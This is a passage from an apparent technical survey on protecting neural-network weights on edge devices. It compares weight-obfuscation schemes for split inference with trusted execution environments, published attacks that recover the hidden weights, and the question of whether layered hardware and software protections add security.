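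*SLIP* (2024) decomposes each weight matrix into two parts. The more sensitive part stays on a secure processor, while the other part, which needs most of the computation, runs on an unprotected one. The paper claims a security proof, no loss of accuracy and little added delay.

### Hiding only a few weights

NNSplitter (2023) hides only the weights that matter most. It finds them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), replaces them with wrong values, and stores the correct values in the TEE. Without the correct values, the released model is useless, even though the scheme changes only about 0.002% of the weights, which would be about 500 of the 25 million in ResNet-50.

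In tests by Zhou and colleagues, NNSplitter's released models averaged 39.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the originals. An attacker who tried to repair the damage restored accuracy to 90.5%.

NNSplitter kept its overhead low by altering only a few weights, but it failed because an attacker needed to find and replace only those few. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) make the same criticism in *MirageNet* and add that the altered weights can be found by their values. They cite earlier work showing that a trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and that replaced weights disturb this curve.

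### Permutation and scaling

Later schemes changed every weight in the layers they released. SOTER (2022) multiplies whole layers by secret numbers and keeps a fifth of the layers in the TEE. ShadowNet (2023) reorders and scales the filters of convolutional layers. TransLinkGuard (2024) reorders the weights of language models and uses a different order for neighbouring layers, so the TEE has to rearrange the data between them. TSQP (2025) scales the weights of networks that use low-precision whole numbers.

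All of these operations need little compute from the TEE, and none of them changes the direction of a column of weights. In the worked example, the column [2 4] became [10 20], which is five times as long but points the same way. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the matching column in the public base model might be [2.1 4], which points in nearly the same direction. Someone with the public model can therefore recognise which column is which, however the TEE reorders them.

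*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that five widely used schemes for hiding the weights were vulnerable to an attack called ArrowMatch. The attack used the public model and a small number of the device's answers to build a working copy of the protected model. Permutation and scaling failed because they preserve the directions of the weight columns, which an attacker can already get from the public model.

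### ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which still scales and reorders the columns but also adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each. For a column w with secret scale p and secret multiplier q, the accelerator receives pw + qv.

In the worked example, let v be the sum of the two columns, [3 7]. The TEE adds 4 times v to the first released column, [10 20], and 10 times v to the second, [2 6]. The accelerator now holds

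O(W) = [[22, 32], [48, 76]]

and returns [118 184]. The TEE multiplies X by v once, which gives 17. It subtracts 4 × 17 from 118 and 10 × 17 from 184 to get [50 14], and then proceeds as before. For a 768 × 768 layer, the extra step takes about 1,500 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of the 589,824 the accelerator does.

This defeated ArrowMatch, whose copies became almost as poor as those of a thief who saw only the device's answers. Wang and colleagues report that, on an Intel processor with SGX, ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in the TEE.

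They also claimed a mathematical guarantee, based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). In LWE, someone has to find secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large number. Cryptographers believe that this is hard, and several modern encryption schemes depend on it. ArrowCloak's argument rewrites the relation between the public and released weights so that it looks like an LWE problem:

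W_pre = W_obf · S + (W_pre − W_vic).

Here W_pre is the public base model, W_obf is the model the accelerator holds, W_vic is the private model, and S undoes the obfuscation. S corresponds to the secret, and the changes made by fine-tuning correspond to the random errors.

Liu and colleagues found several gaps in this argument. The most basic is that it shows only that ArrowCloak can be written as an LWE problem. To prove ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, it would need to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. A special case can be easier than the general problem, just as finding a factor of a large number is hard in general but easy if the number is even. The rounding in the argument also leaves an extra factor in the equation. Finally, LWE uses random equations and errors that are independent of them, whereas in ArrowCloak both come from the same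 model.

*MOSAIC*, a preprint that Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released on 31 July 2026, had also identified a flaw in the LWE argument. That flaw alone didn't show that the scheme could be broken, and the two attacks that settled the question came in August and September.

### The attacks of August and September 2026

In August, Liu and colleagues described ArrowRevelio, an attack that recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column order that ArrowCloak hides, in six combinations of model and task. The attacker had the obfuscated weights that ArrowCloak gives to the accelerator and the exact public model that the vendor had fine-tuned. The attacker had no training data and didn't query the device or attack the TEE.

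On the three classification models, the recovered copies gave the same answer as the original on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The lowest figure was for an image classifier with 100 categories, whose copy was 90.78% accurate, compared with 92.37% for the original. The highest was for BERT-base, whose copy was slightly more accurate than the original. For a model that outlines growths in medical images, the copy's output matched the original's on 98.35%. Copies of two image generators kept the main subject but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds. The whole attack on BERT-base took under 12 seconds.

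ArrowCloak failed because it shifted all of a layer's columns along the same vector. Each column looked disguised on its own, but examining them together revealed the shared shift.

An obvious fix is to use more mask vectors. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column of the table compares the arithmetic needed to remove the masks with the arithmetic needed to run the protected multiplications entirely in the TEE.

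| Mask vectors per layer | Copy agrees with the original | TEE's work to remove the masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the published design) | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than chance, so 512 vectors protected the model. But with that many vectors, the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as it would have done without the accelerator. The table shows the trade-off between security and speed more clearly than any other result in this literature, though only for one kind of mask on one model.

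The attack also depended on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues gave it a GPT-2 that someone else had trained independently, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, again close to random guessing. A vendor that trains from scratch, or starts from a model it never published, would be much safer from this attack. But few vendors are likely to pay for that just to make an obfuscation scheme work, and a vendor that starts from a public model can't easily hide which one, because comparing the two candidates clearly identified the correct GPT-2.

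In September, Zhou and colleagues attacked the whole family of masks that need little computation. Their attacker had the public base model, answers or labelled examples equal to at most 1% of the training data, and several differently obfuscated versions of the same weights, collected as the TEE changed its secrets. They tested the attack, called Collapse, on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average over ten combinations of model and task. The original models were 91.1% accurate, and an attacker who used only the public model and the labelled examples reached 62.5%.

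| Scheme | Accuracy of the released weights as they stand | Accuracy of the attacker's copy | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% | It changes too few weights |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% | Its mask covers only a few directions, and the weights show in all the others |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% | Scaling keeps each column's direction |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% | Reordering keeps each column intact |
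| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% | Its columns share one mask vector |
| All four masks combined | 39.7% | 90.0% | Each column can still be told apart from the others |

The second column shows why these schemes looked secure. Running the released weights, or using them as the starting point for training a copy, gave worse results than ignoring them, so any of these defences looks perfect if those are the only attacks tested.

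*LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported that its low-rank masks left a thief with 0.94 times the accuracy of the reference, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods, and that the protected model took only 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one. Less than a year later, Collapse copied models protected this way almost perfectly. The last row of the table matters because a vendor might hope to make a strong mask by combining several weak ones. Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining such masks, which bears on whether protections add up more generally.

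Frequent changes to the secrets made matters worse, because each change gave the attacker another disguised version of the same weights to compare with the others. Oesch and colleagues' suggestion, described earlier, of drawing a new shuffle and new scales for every inference makes sense against someone who measures the chip's power use and can't read the weights. In split inference, though, the attacker can read the accelerator's memory and collect the disguised versions.

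Both attacks have been run only on research implementations, and Zhou and colleagues ran each test in their main comparison only once. But both attacks assume an attacker who only watches the data entering the accelerator. An attacker who also tampered with the accelerator's results would have more options, so the experiments probably don't overstate the danger.

### Current proposals

Zhou and colleagues' own proposal mixes columns together, so that no released column is a disguised copy of a single original. In the worked example, the TEE could multiply W by the mixing matrix M = [[1, 2], [1, 3]], which gives

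WM = [[3, 8], [7, 18]].

The accelerator returns [17 44], and multiplying this by the inverse of M, [[3, −2], [−1, 1]], gives [7 10]. In a full-sized layer, each released column combines two original columns, which keeps the TEE's work small. The scheme also mixes the rows, by applying a second matrix to the input before the accelerator receives it, and adds the earlier sparse and low-rank masks:

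X′ = X·M₁ and O(W) = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are mixing matrices, S is a sparse mask and L is a low-rank one.

Against this design, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about what an attacker gets by ignoring the released weights. For the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the copy was 1.31 times as accurate as the reference on one task, though still far less accurate than the original. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues built the attack for older schemes and didn't adapt it to this one, and they don't claim that the design is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also withstood the best attack available when it was published.

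The new scheme takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds in the prototype, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Only about 5 of the new scheme's 903 milliseconds were spent on the graphics processor, and nearly all the rest went on moving data in and out of the TEE and on masking and unmasking it. At that rate, the model's twelve blocks would take about 11 seconds, though the prototype is unoptimised.

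Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, tackle this problem directly. The TEE obfuscates the whole model once, before it is used, and then takes part only twice per inference: it masks the input at the start and unmasks the result at the end. In a simplified form, the masks of neighbouring layers cancel. If the first layer's weights are released as A⁻¹W₁B and the second layer's as B⁻¹W₂C, then

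(XA)(A⁻¹W₁B)(B⁻¹W₂C) = XW₁W₂C,

and the TEE needs to know only A and C. Here A, B and C are secret random matrices. Because the TEE doesn't have to correct each layer separately, the masks can be dense. The difficulty is ReLU and similar functions, which come between the layers and don't let a dense mask pass through. Amulet disguises them by folding their inputs into larger matrices, computing on those, and extracting the result afterwards.

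Mao and colleagues ran models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2 and measured 2.8 to 4.8 times the latency of the unprotected versions. Their method was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE and about 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier obfuscation method. Its outputs differed from those of the unprotected models only by small rounding errors.

Amulet claims an information-theoretic proof that the obfuscated model reveals nothing about the original weights. Such a proof would be stronger than a test against known attacks because it would hold for any attacker. The claim deserves careful checking, since multiplying a matrix by invertible masks always preserves some of its properties, such as its rank (the number of independent rows). ArrowCloak's failed argument is another reason to wait for outside review. The attack papers of August and September 2026 didn't test Amulet.

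MirageNet protects the filters of convolutional networks. Its scheme, called ConvShatter, rewrites a filter W as

W = B + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …,

where the P's are filters shared by the whole layer and B is what remains. The accelerator applies the B's, the shared filters and a number of decoys, all in shuffled order. The TEE holds the coefficients and the order, combines the right outputs and discards the decoys. Like Slalom, it also adds noise to the input and removes it afterwards with a result computed in advance.

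Zheng and colleagues tested ConvShatter against attackers with up to 10% of the training data and report that the best stealing attacks did no better than random guessing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker with that much data could ignore the released weights and train a copy from the public model, which should beat random guessing. The result may mean that the attacks used the data poorly. The security argument is informal, and the shared filters raise the same question as ArrowCloak's shared vector. The paper's abstract also gives a 16% reduction in overhead next to an instruction to replace the figure with the real one, so that number is unreliable.

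Unlike the lightweight masks, *MOSAIC* tries to build on established cryptography. According to a short summary by the security firm zkSecurity, it masks the multiplications of language models with 70 billion weights and bases its security on LWE and a related problem, learning parity with noise. zkSecurity also reports that the masked model matched ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. A commenter on the summary objects that one benchmark can't validate the approximate arithmetic, because small errors could build up when a model writes a long answer.

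If MOSAIC's reduction shows that breaking it is at least as hard as solving LWE, its security would have a much stronger basis than ArrowCloak's did. Its suitability for edge devices is less clear. Even at one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB, about three times the memory of the largest phones, so the demonstration applies to much larger machines than the cameras and phones where split inference is most needed.

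Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another scheme for language models in the 2026 conference paper *SLIM*, write that the schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call on the TEE so often, while the efficient ones are insecure. Amulet is the clearest attempt to be both secure and fast, but it still makes a model take at least 2.8 times as long to run. Isolating the accelerator, as ASGARD does, adds far less time. On a device whose accelerator can be isolated that way, split inference is hard to justify on speed, and its security depends on masks that have so far been much easier to break than the TEE's own barrier.

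## Do software and hardware protections add up?

Split inference makes the software and hardware protections depend on each other, because guarding the TEE's secrets is pointless if someone can undo the masks without them. A vendor can also keep the two protections separate, for example by obfuscating a model, encrypting the result and shipping it to a camera whose accelerator decrypts weights inside the chip. A thief may then face two obstacles instead of one, but the extra obstacle is worth adding only if the thief has to get past it.

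### Covering different attackers

The main argument for layering is that no single defence works against every attacker. Oesch and colleagues give the example of the TEE, which is weak against physical attacks, doesn't make the model harder to fool, and doesn't protect the rest of the fleet once one device is compromised. The table summarises their comparison of eight kinds of defence, using the four attacker profiles described earlier (query access, software control, device capture and laboratory access).

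| Defence | Attacker | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated start-up and updates, with no return to old versions | Software control, device capture | Only approved software and models run | An approved model may itself be malicious |
| TEE isolation | Software control, some device capture | Protects code, data and keys from untrusted software | Coverage of accelerators and resistance to physical attack vary by chip |
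| Encrypted FPGA configuration | Software control, device capture | Keeps the circuit secret and unaltered | External weights, wiring and leakage need their own protection |
| Masking and shuffling | Some device capture | Makes side-channel attacks harder | High cost, and attackers may adapt |
| A different model on each device | Anyone who has already extracted a model | An attack on one device works less well on others | No help if devices share keys or software flaws |
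| Models bound to hardware | Query access to device capture, depending on the scheme | A copied model doesn't work properly elsewhere | Queries may get round it |
| Attestation and monitoring | Software control, device capture | Evidence that a device is in an approved state | Untested inputs and later behaviour |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Anyone who has leaked a model | Proof of ownership, or the identity of the leaking device | Private use of a stolen model |

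None of the eight defences is claimed to stop an attacker with laboratory access. The table lists query access only for hardware-bound models, and an attacker may be able to bypass those with queries. A vendor that used all eight defences would therefore still have little protection against someone who trains a copy of the model on the device's outputs.

Weight encryption doesn't stop someone from training a copy on a network's outputs, so a defence against copying could add protection. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues, 2022) takes a software defence, giving slightly wrong answers, and builds it into a circuit. The circuit cuts digits off the network's scores before turning them into probabilities. This usually leaves the winning class unchanged but distorts the other probabilities, which misleads a copy trained on them. Across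 five small image classifiers, the copies lost at least 15% of their accuracy, and the circuit needed no extra hardware. With the most severe cut, the owner's network lost 1% to 7% of its accuracy.

Another test in the same paper casts doubt on this result. When the device revealed only the winning class, the copies were among the most accurate. A device that cuts digits off its scores still reveals the winning class, so a thief who used only that would probably make a more accurate copy than the thief in the main test did.

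Chip designers have made a similar case for layers of protection. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, studied logic locking, which adds gates to a chip so that it works only with a secret key. They argue that the key needs protection in storage, on the wires that carry it and in the circuits that manufacturers use to test the chip. Even if a design resists attacks through its inputs and outputs, an attacker can still extract the key with a microscopic probe. If the lock has only one defence, it fails when that defence fails. They propose six layers, but they don't measure how much longer a layered chip resists attack.

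### Limiting the damage afterwards

Software protection can also be useful after the hardware protection has failed. Oesch and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough resources will extract something from a captured device, and they advise vendors to make whatever is extracted less valuable.

Giving each device a different model is one way to do this. VeilNN's varied models made adversarial examples less likely to work on other devices. But adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, so different weights don't guarantee different weaknesses. Researchers have trained groups of networks to have different weaknesses, but they wanted to make the whole group robust when it votes on an answer. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether this helps when each device runs only one of the networks. They also expect the benefit to shrink as an attacker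 captures more devices. The vendor also has to train, test and update many models.

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. Uchida and colleagues put the mark in the weights, while Adi and colleagues trained the model to respond in a distinctive way to secret inputs. A mark that is the same on every device identifies only the vendor, so finding out who leaked the model requires a different mark, or fingerprint, on each device.

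Fourteen bits allow 16,384 combinations, enough to give each of 10,000 cameras its own fingerprint. But two customers who compare their copies may be able to find the bits that differ, about seven on average, and mix them into a new fingerprint. Because the vendor has assigned about 61% of the combinations, the new fingerprint would often point to an innocent customer. With 64 bits, an accidental match would be extremely unlikely. The fingerprint also has to survive if a thief retrains the model, removes some of its weights or trains a new model on its answers.

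Fingerprints and varied models could complement each other. An attacker can find a fingerprint by comparing two copies if it is the only difference between them, but VeilNN changes so much that the fingerprint should be harder to find. Both make distribution harder in the same way, but neither stops a thief from using a stolen model privately. Watermarks are therefore most useful against competitors who sell products that the vendor can buy and test.

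### The case against layering

Obfuscation may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who can defeat good hardware. Someone who can recover weights from inside a chip has skill, time and equipment, and can probably analyse a program too. They may not even need to analyse it. Sun and colleagues point out that a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it, in which case the software layer hardly slows the thief down.

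Combined protections also have to share a device's limited processing power and memory. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2024 survey of machine learning on microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues concluded that masking, obfuscation and TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, need too much computation for these devices. Secure start-up and hardware locks on reading the chip's memory remained practical. The vendor of such a device therefore has to choose between protections.

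Adding software protection can weaken the hardware's protection. Suppose a network on STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 needs 3.5 MB of the chip's 4 MB of memory for its activations, and the software protection adds 20% to memory use, as ModelObfuscator does on phones. The network then needs 4.2 MB, so some activations have to cross the circuit board unencrypted to external memory. Renaming a network layer could do more harm if it forces the main processor to run that layer, because the layer's weights would then be in working memory in plaintext.

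Every layer also adds code, and a bug in code that handles secrets can expose them. In the shuffling methods described earlier, for example, the code that chose the random order leaked that order through its power use.

The last objection is that a weak layer can make a vendor overconfident. Some of the apps that Sun and colleagues studied had more than one protection. One text-recognition app encrypted both its model and the program that decrypted it. Another app encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that its malware detector used as input. Sun and colleagues got past the protections in both cases by examining the running app. The extra encryption didn't help because every encrypted part had to appear as plaintext in the phone's memory.

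Some software developers bought models with a licence that the software checked before decrypting them. This check was a weak second barrier because the apps shipped the licence in an unprotected file. The study found 60 cases of several apps sharing one licence, including one licence that 12 apps used, though some of this sharing may have been legitimate.

### When the effort adds up

Suppose recovering weights from a chip takes 100 days and undoing the obfuscation takes 5. The table shows what the obfuscation adds for three thieves with different aims. The numbers are invented.

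| What the thief wants | Hardware | Obfuscation | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 100 days | 5 days | None | 105 days |
| A working copy, in any form | 100 days | None | None | 100 days |
| A model that gives similar answers | None | None | 3 days of queries and training | 3 days |

In general, if c(r, l) is the work needed to defeat layer l on route r, the protection is worth

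cost = min over routes r of Σ c(r, l),

where the sum includes only the layers that the thief meets on that route. A new layer raises the cost only if it lies on the cheapest route. For a thief who is happy with similar answers, neither layer matters, and a limit on queries would do more than either. If the thief can read the memory of the main processor after it has decrypted the weights, the 100 days disappear as well.

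The sum can also understate the value of being able to change the software. If the thief finds a permanent flaw in the chip, the 100 days of work are needed only once. If the vendor then releases a new model every month with new obfuscation, the thief needs 5 more days for each one, or 160 days for a year's releases. The obfuscation then adds 60% to the thief's work, compared with the 5% in the first row. This requires each obfuscation to be new to the thief. If the vendor runs the same tool with different random numbers, the thief can probably automate the work after the first month.

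Hardware encryption can also make varied models much more effective. If a thief needs five devices to work out the original model behind the variations, the work takes 25 days with software protection alone and up to 525 days with hardware encryption as well. This assumes that each device is as hard to open as the first, which isn't true if the thief has found a flaw common to the whole product line.

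### What cryptographers know about stacked ciphers

Cryptographers have studied a similar question about encrypting a message several times. In 1985, Even and Goldreich proved that a cascade, a chain of ciphers with independent keys, is at least as hard to break as any cipher in it. Their proof shows that anyone who can break the chain can also break any one of its ciphers, by choosing keys for the others, building the chain around that cipher and using the same method.

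Maurer and Massey (1993), in *Cascade Ciphers*, showed that this result needs a restrictive assumption. It holds only if the attacker can't exploit knowledge of which messages are likely. They gave a small counterexample with an alphabet of four letters and two possible keys for each cipher:

| Cipher | Key | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | C | D | A | B |
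| First | 1 | C | D | B | A |
| Second | 0 | C | D | A | B |
| Second | 1 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose the sender only sends A or B. The second cipher is then perfectly secure on its own, because it turns each of them into C or D with equal probability. But if the first cipher is applied before it, A always becomes C and then A again, and B becomes D and then B, so the chain leaves every message unencrypted.

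Maurer and Massey proved that a chain of ciphers is always at least as hard to break as its first cipher. If the order of the ciphers doesn't matter, any of them could be first, so the chain is at least as strong as the strongest. Order doesn't matter for ciphers that XOR the data with a keystream, such as the counter mode that many accelerator designs use.

This gives some support to encrypting a model in both hardware and software. A vendor could encrypt the weights for the accelerator and then encrypt the file again for delivery. Because the hardware encryption comes first, adding a second layer with an independent key can't weaken it. The software removes the outer layer when it loads the model, and the accelerator removes the inner one as it uses the weights. The outer layer therefore protects the model only in storage and on the network.

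The keys have to be independent. The toy cipher described earlier turned the weight 0x2A into 0x76 with the keystream 0x5C, and encrypting 0x76 with the same keystream gives 0x2A again. ST's cipher has the same property, so a developer who encrypted the weights twice with the same settings would store them in plaintext.

Gaži and Maurer note in *Cascade Encryption Revisited* that encrypting twice, even with independent keys, is barely more secure than encrypting once. DES, an old standard cipher, has a 56-bit key, so two keys total 112 bits. But an attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message with every possible first key, decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key, and look for a match. This takes about 2⁵⁷ steps instead of 2¹¹², because the work for the two layers adds instead of multiplying. Using an idealised model of a cipher, Gaži and Maurer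 proved that triple encryption with DES's key and block sizes is secure up to about 2⁷⁸ queries, and fivefold encryption up to 2⁸³.

### Stacking obfuscations

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved a similar theorem about the masks used in split inference. If a TEE applies two masks in turn, it can still recover the correct answer, and the combination is no easier to attack than either mask alone. The TEE's total work is the sum of the work for each mask.

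The proof also builds the chain around one of its parts. In the earlier worked example, the TEE swapped the columns of [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and scaled them by 5 and 2 to get [[10, 2], [20, 6]]. Someone with a method for attacking models masked in both ways can also attack a model whose columns are only swapped, [[2, 1], [4, 3]]. They can scale the columns by 5 and 2 themselves to get [[10, 2], [20, 6]], then use their method.

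The theorem requires that an attacker who sees only one mask can recreate everything an attacker facing both would see, with exactly the same probabilities. That includes the inputs, the masked weights and the accelerator's results, for the same number of observations. This could fail if the two masks share a secret, because the attacker then can't choose the second mask independently. The theorem also doesn't cover a layer that gives the attacker more observations, as frequent mask changes do.

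"No weaker" is a comparison, so it gives no security if both masks are weak. Zhou and colleagues also proved that stacking the four common masks soon stops adding anything. Two swaps are the same as one different swap, and scaling a column by 5 and then by 2 is the same as scaling it by 10. Two sparse masks combine into one that is slightly less sparse, and low-rank masks combine in a similar way. Any efficient combination of the four, however long, therefore reduces to

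(W + S + L)DΠ,

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one set of scales D and one reordering Π.

In the earlier comparison, their attack defeated this combination almost as completely as it did the individual schemes. On the image classifier, the most accurate copy was the one made from the combined masks. So although the theorem guarantees that a second mask increases the TEE's work, the mask may not improve security.

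### Where layers collide

Periodically rearranging the weights helps against one attacker but causes trouble elsewhere. Oesch and colleagues suggest using a new shuffle and new scales at each start or inference to counter side-channel attackers, and an NXP patent application published in 2024 describes the same method.

Its effect is probably modest. Shuffling moves the weights without hiding them, and scaling by positive numbers leaves their signs unchanged. If the device rearranges the weights only at startup, an attacker who has a camera can leave it on. At 30 images per second, the camera processes about 2.6 million images a day with the same arrangement. Rearranging ResNet-50's weights for every image would mean writing 750 MB per second, or 7.5% of what the Samsung phone accelerator mentioned earlier can read from memory per second.

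Scaling eight-bit weights may also slightly change the rearranged network's answers. A weight of 47 can double to 94, but tripling it gives 141, which is above the maximum of 127, and halving it gives 23.5, which the device has to round. The scaling doesn't work with some common alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and the sigmoid function. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method makes it harder to recover a usable model than shuffling and masking already do.

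Rearrangement also defeats the simplest integrity check, which compares a hash of the model with an approved value. Each rearrangement changes the hash, so a legitimate one looks the same as a replacement by an attacker. Oesch and colleagues suggest that the check should instead verify the original model and the code that rearranges it, without revealing the secret arrangement, which they call a research problem. A chip could perhaps avoid part of this problem by checking each block of weights as it arrives from memory and rearranging the weights only afterwards.

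Encryption tied to memory addresses also makes it harder to rearrange weights. Encrypted weights are useless at a new address, so the device has to decrypt them, rearrange them and encrypt them again, with a new version number each time. The STM32N6 is poorly suited to this because ST's software never changes the salt and the accelerator can't write directly to external flash.

Combining a TEE with an FPGA is more promising. In the design that Oesch and colleagues outline, the TEE stores the keys, checks updates and handles attestation, while the FPGA runs the model in a protected circuit. The two complement each other because the TEE is good at controlling access and a custom circuit can include defences against physical measurement.

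The difficulty is in the connection between the TEE and the FPGA. If the TEE sends plaintext weights over exposed wires, an attacker can read them before the FPGA's own protection applies. The link needs encryption and authentication, and attestation has to cover both the TEE and the FPGA. For a camera, protection must also cover the steps before and after the model runs, because someone who alters the image before it reaches the FPGA, or the answer after it leaves, can control the result without touching the model. The design is a proposal, and Oesch and colleagues give no measurements of its speed or security.

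Other layers combine fairly easily because they do different jobs. Cossack Labs' *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps* combines encryption with monitoring for a phone app. A server watches for signs of misuse, such as an account that keeps changing devices or downloading models. It can then ask the user to log in again, restrict the account or tell the app to delete its models. Decoy keys and model files inside the app raise an alarm when someone uses them. This monitoring can detect a thief during the 100 days they spend on the hardware, which encryption alone can't do. But it needs a network connection, and Cossack Labs, which sells security services, acknowledges that a persistent attacker can modify an app to bypass its checks.

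### Who recommends what

Opinions differ mainly on how much to rely on software protection. Sun and colleagues called secure hardware "the most promising approach" in 2020, after finding that obfuscation, encryption and custom file formats could all be defeated. They thought that phones couldn't run whole models in a TEE, and hoped for a secure way to use the graphics processor. ASGARD and TZ-LLM have since provided something similar for accelerators. Cossack Labs recommends several layers but treats obscurity as an addition, "not the foundation of a strong security strategy".

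Surveys are more cautious. Huang and colleagues conclude that existing defences for phones are partial and that each one compromises on security, speed or ease of use. In their view, a model needs protection in every form it takes on the device, from the stored file to the numbers in memory. This supports layering, because few single defences cover all of these forms. A 2025 survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise proposes hybrid methods for protecting users' data, since encryption is secure but slow and adding noise is fast but weak.

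Few researchers have tested how well hardware and software protections work together. Grailoo and colleagues write that their circuit could be combined with software defences against copying, but leave this to future work. Oesch and colleagues warn against assuming that "individually effective mechanisms provide additive protection". They want researchers to test combinations against attackers who know about every layer and adapt to them, and to measure the added energy use, delay, memory and chip area together. For defences that vary the model between devices, they also want results for different numbers of captured devices. Zhou and colleagues' attack on the combined masks is close to such a test, but it covered only masks in split inference. A similar test for a chip that decrypts its own weights would compare the same accelerator with and without the software layer, and measure how much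 longer the best attack takes when the layer is present.
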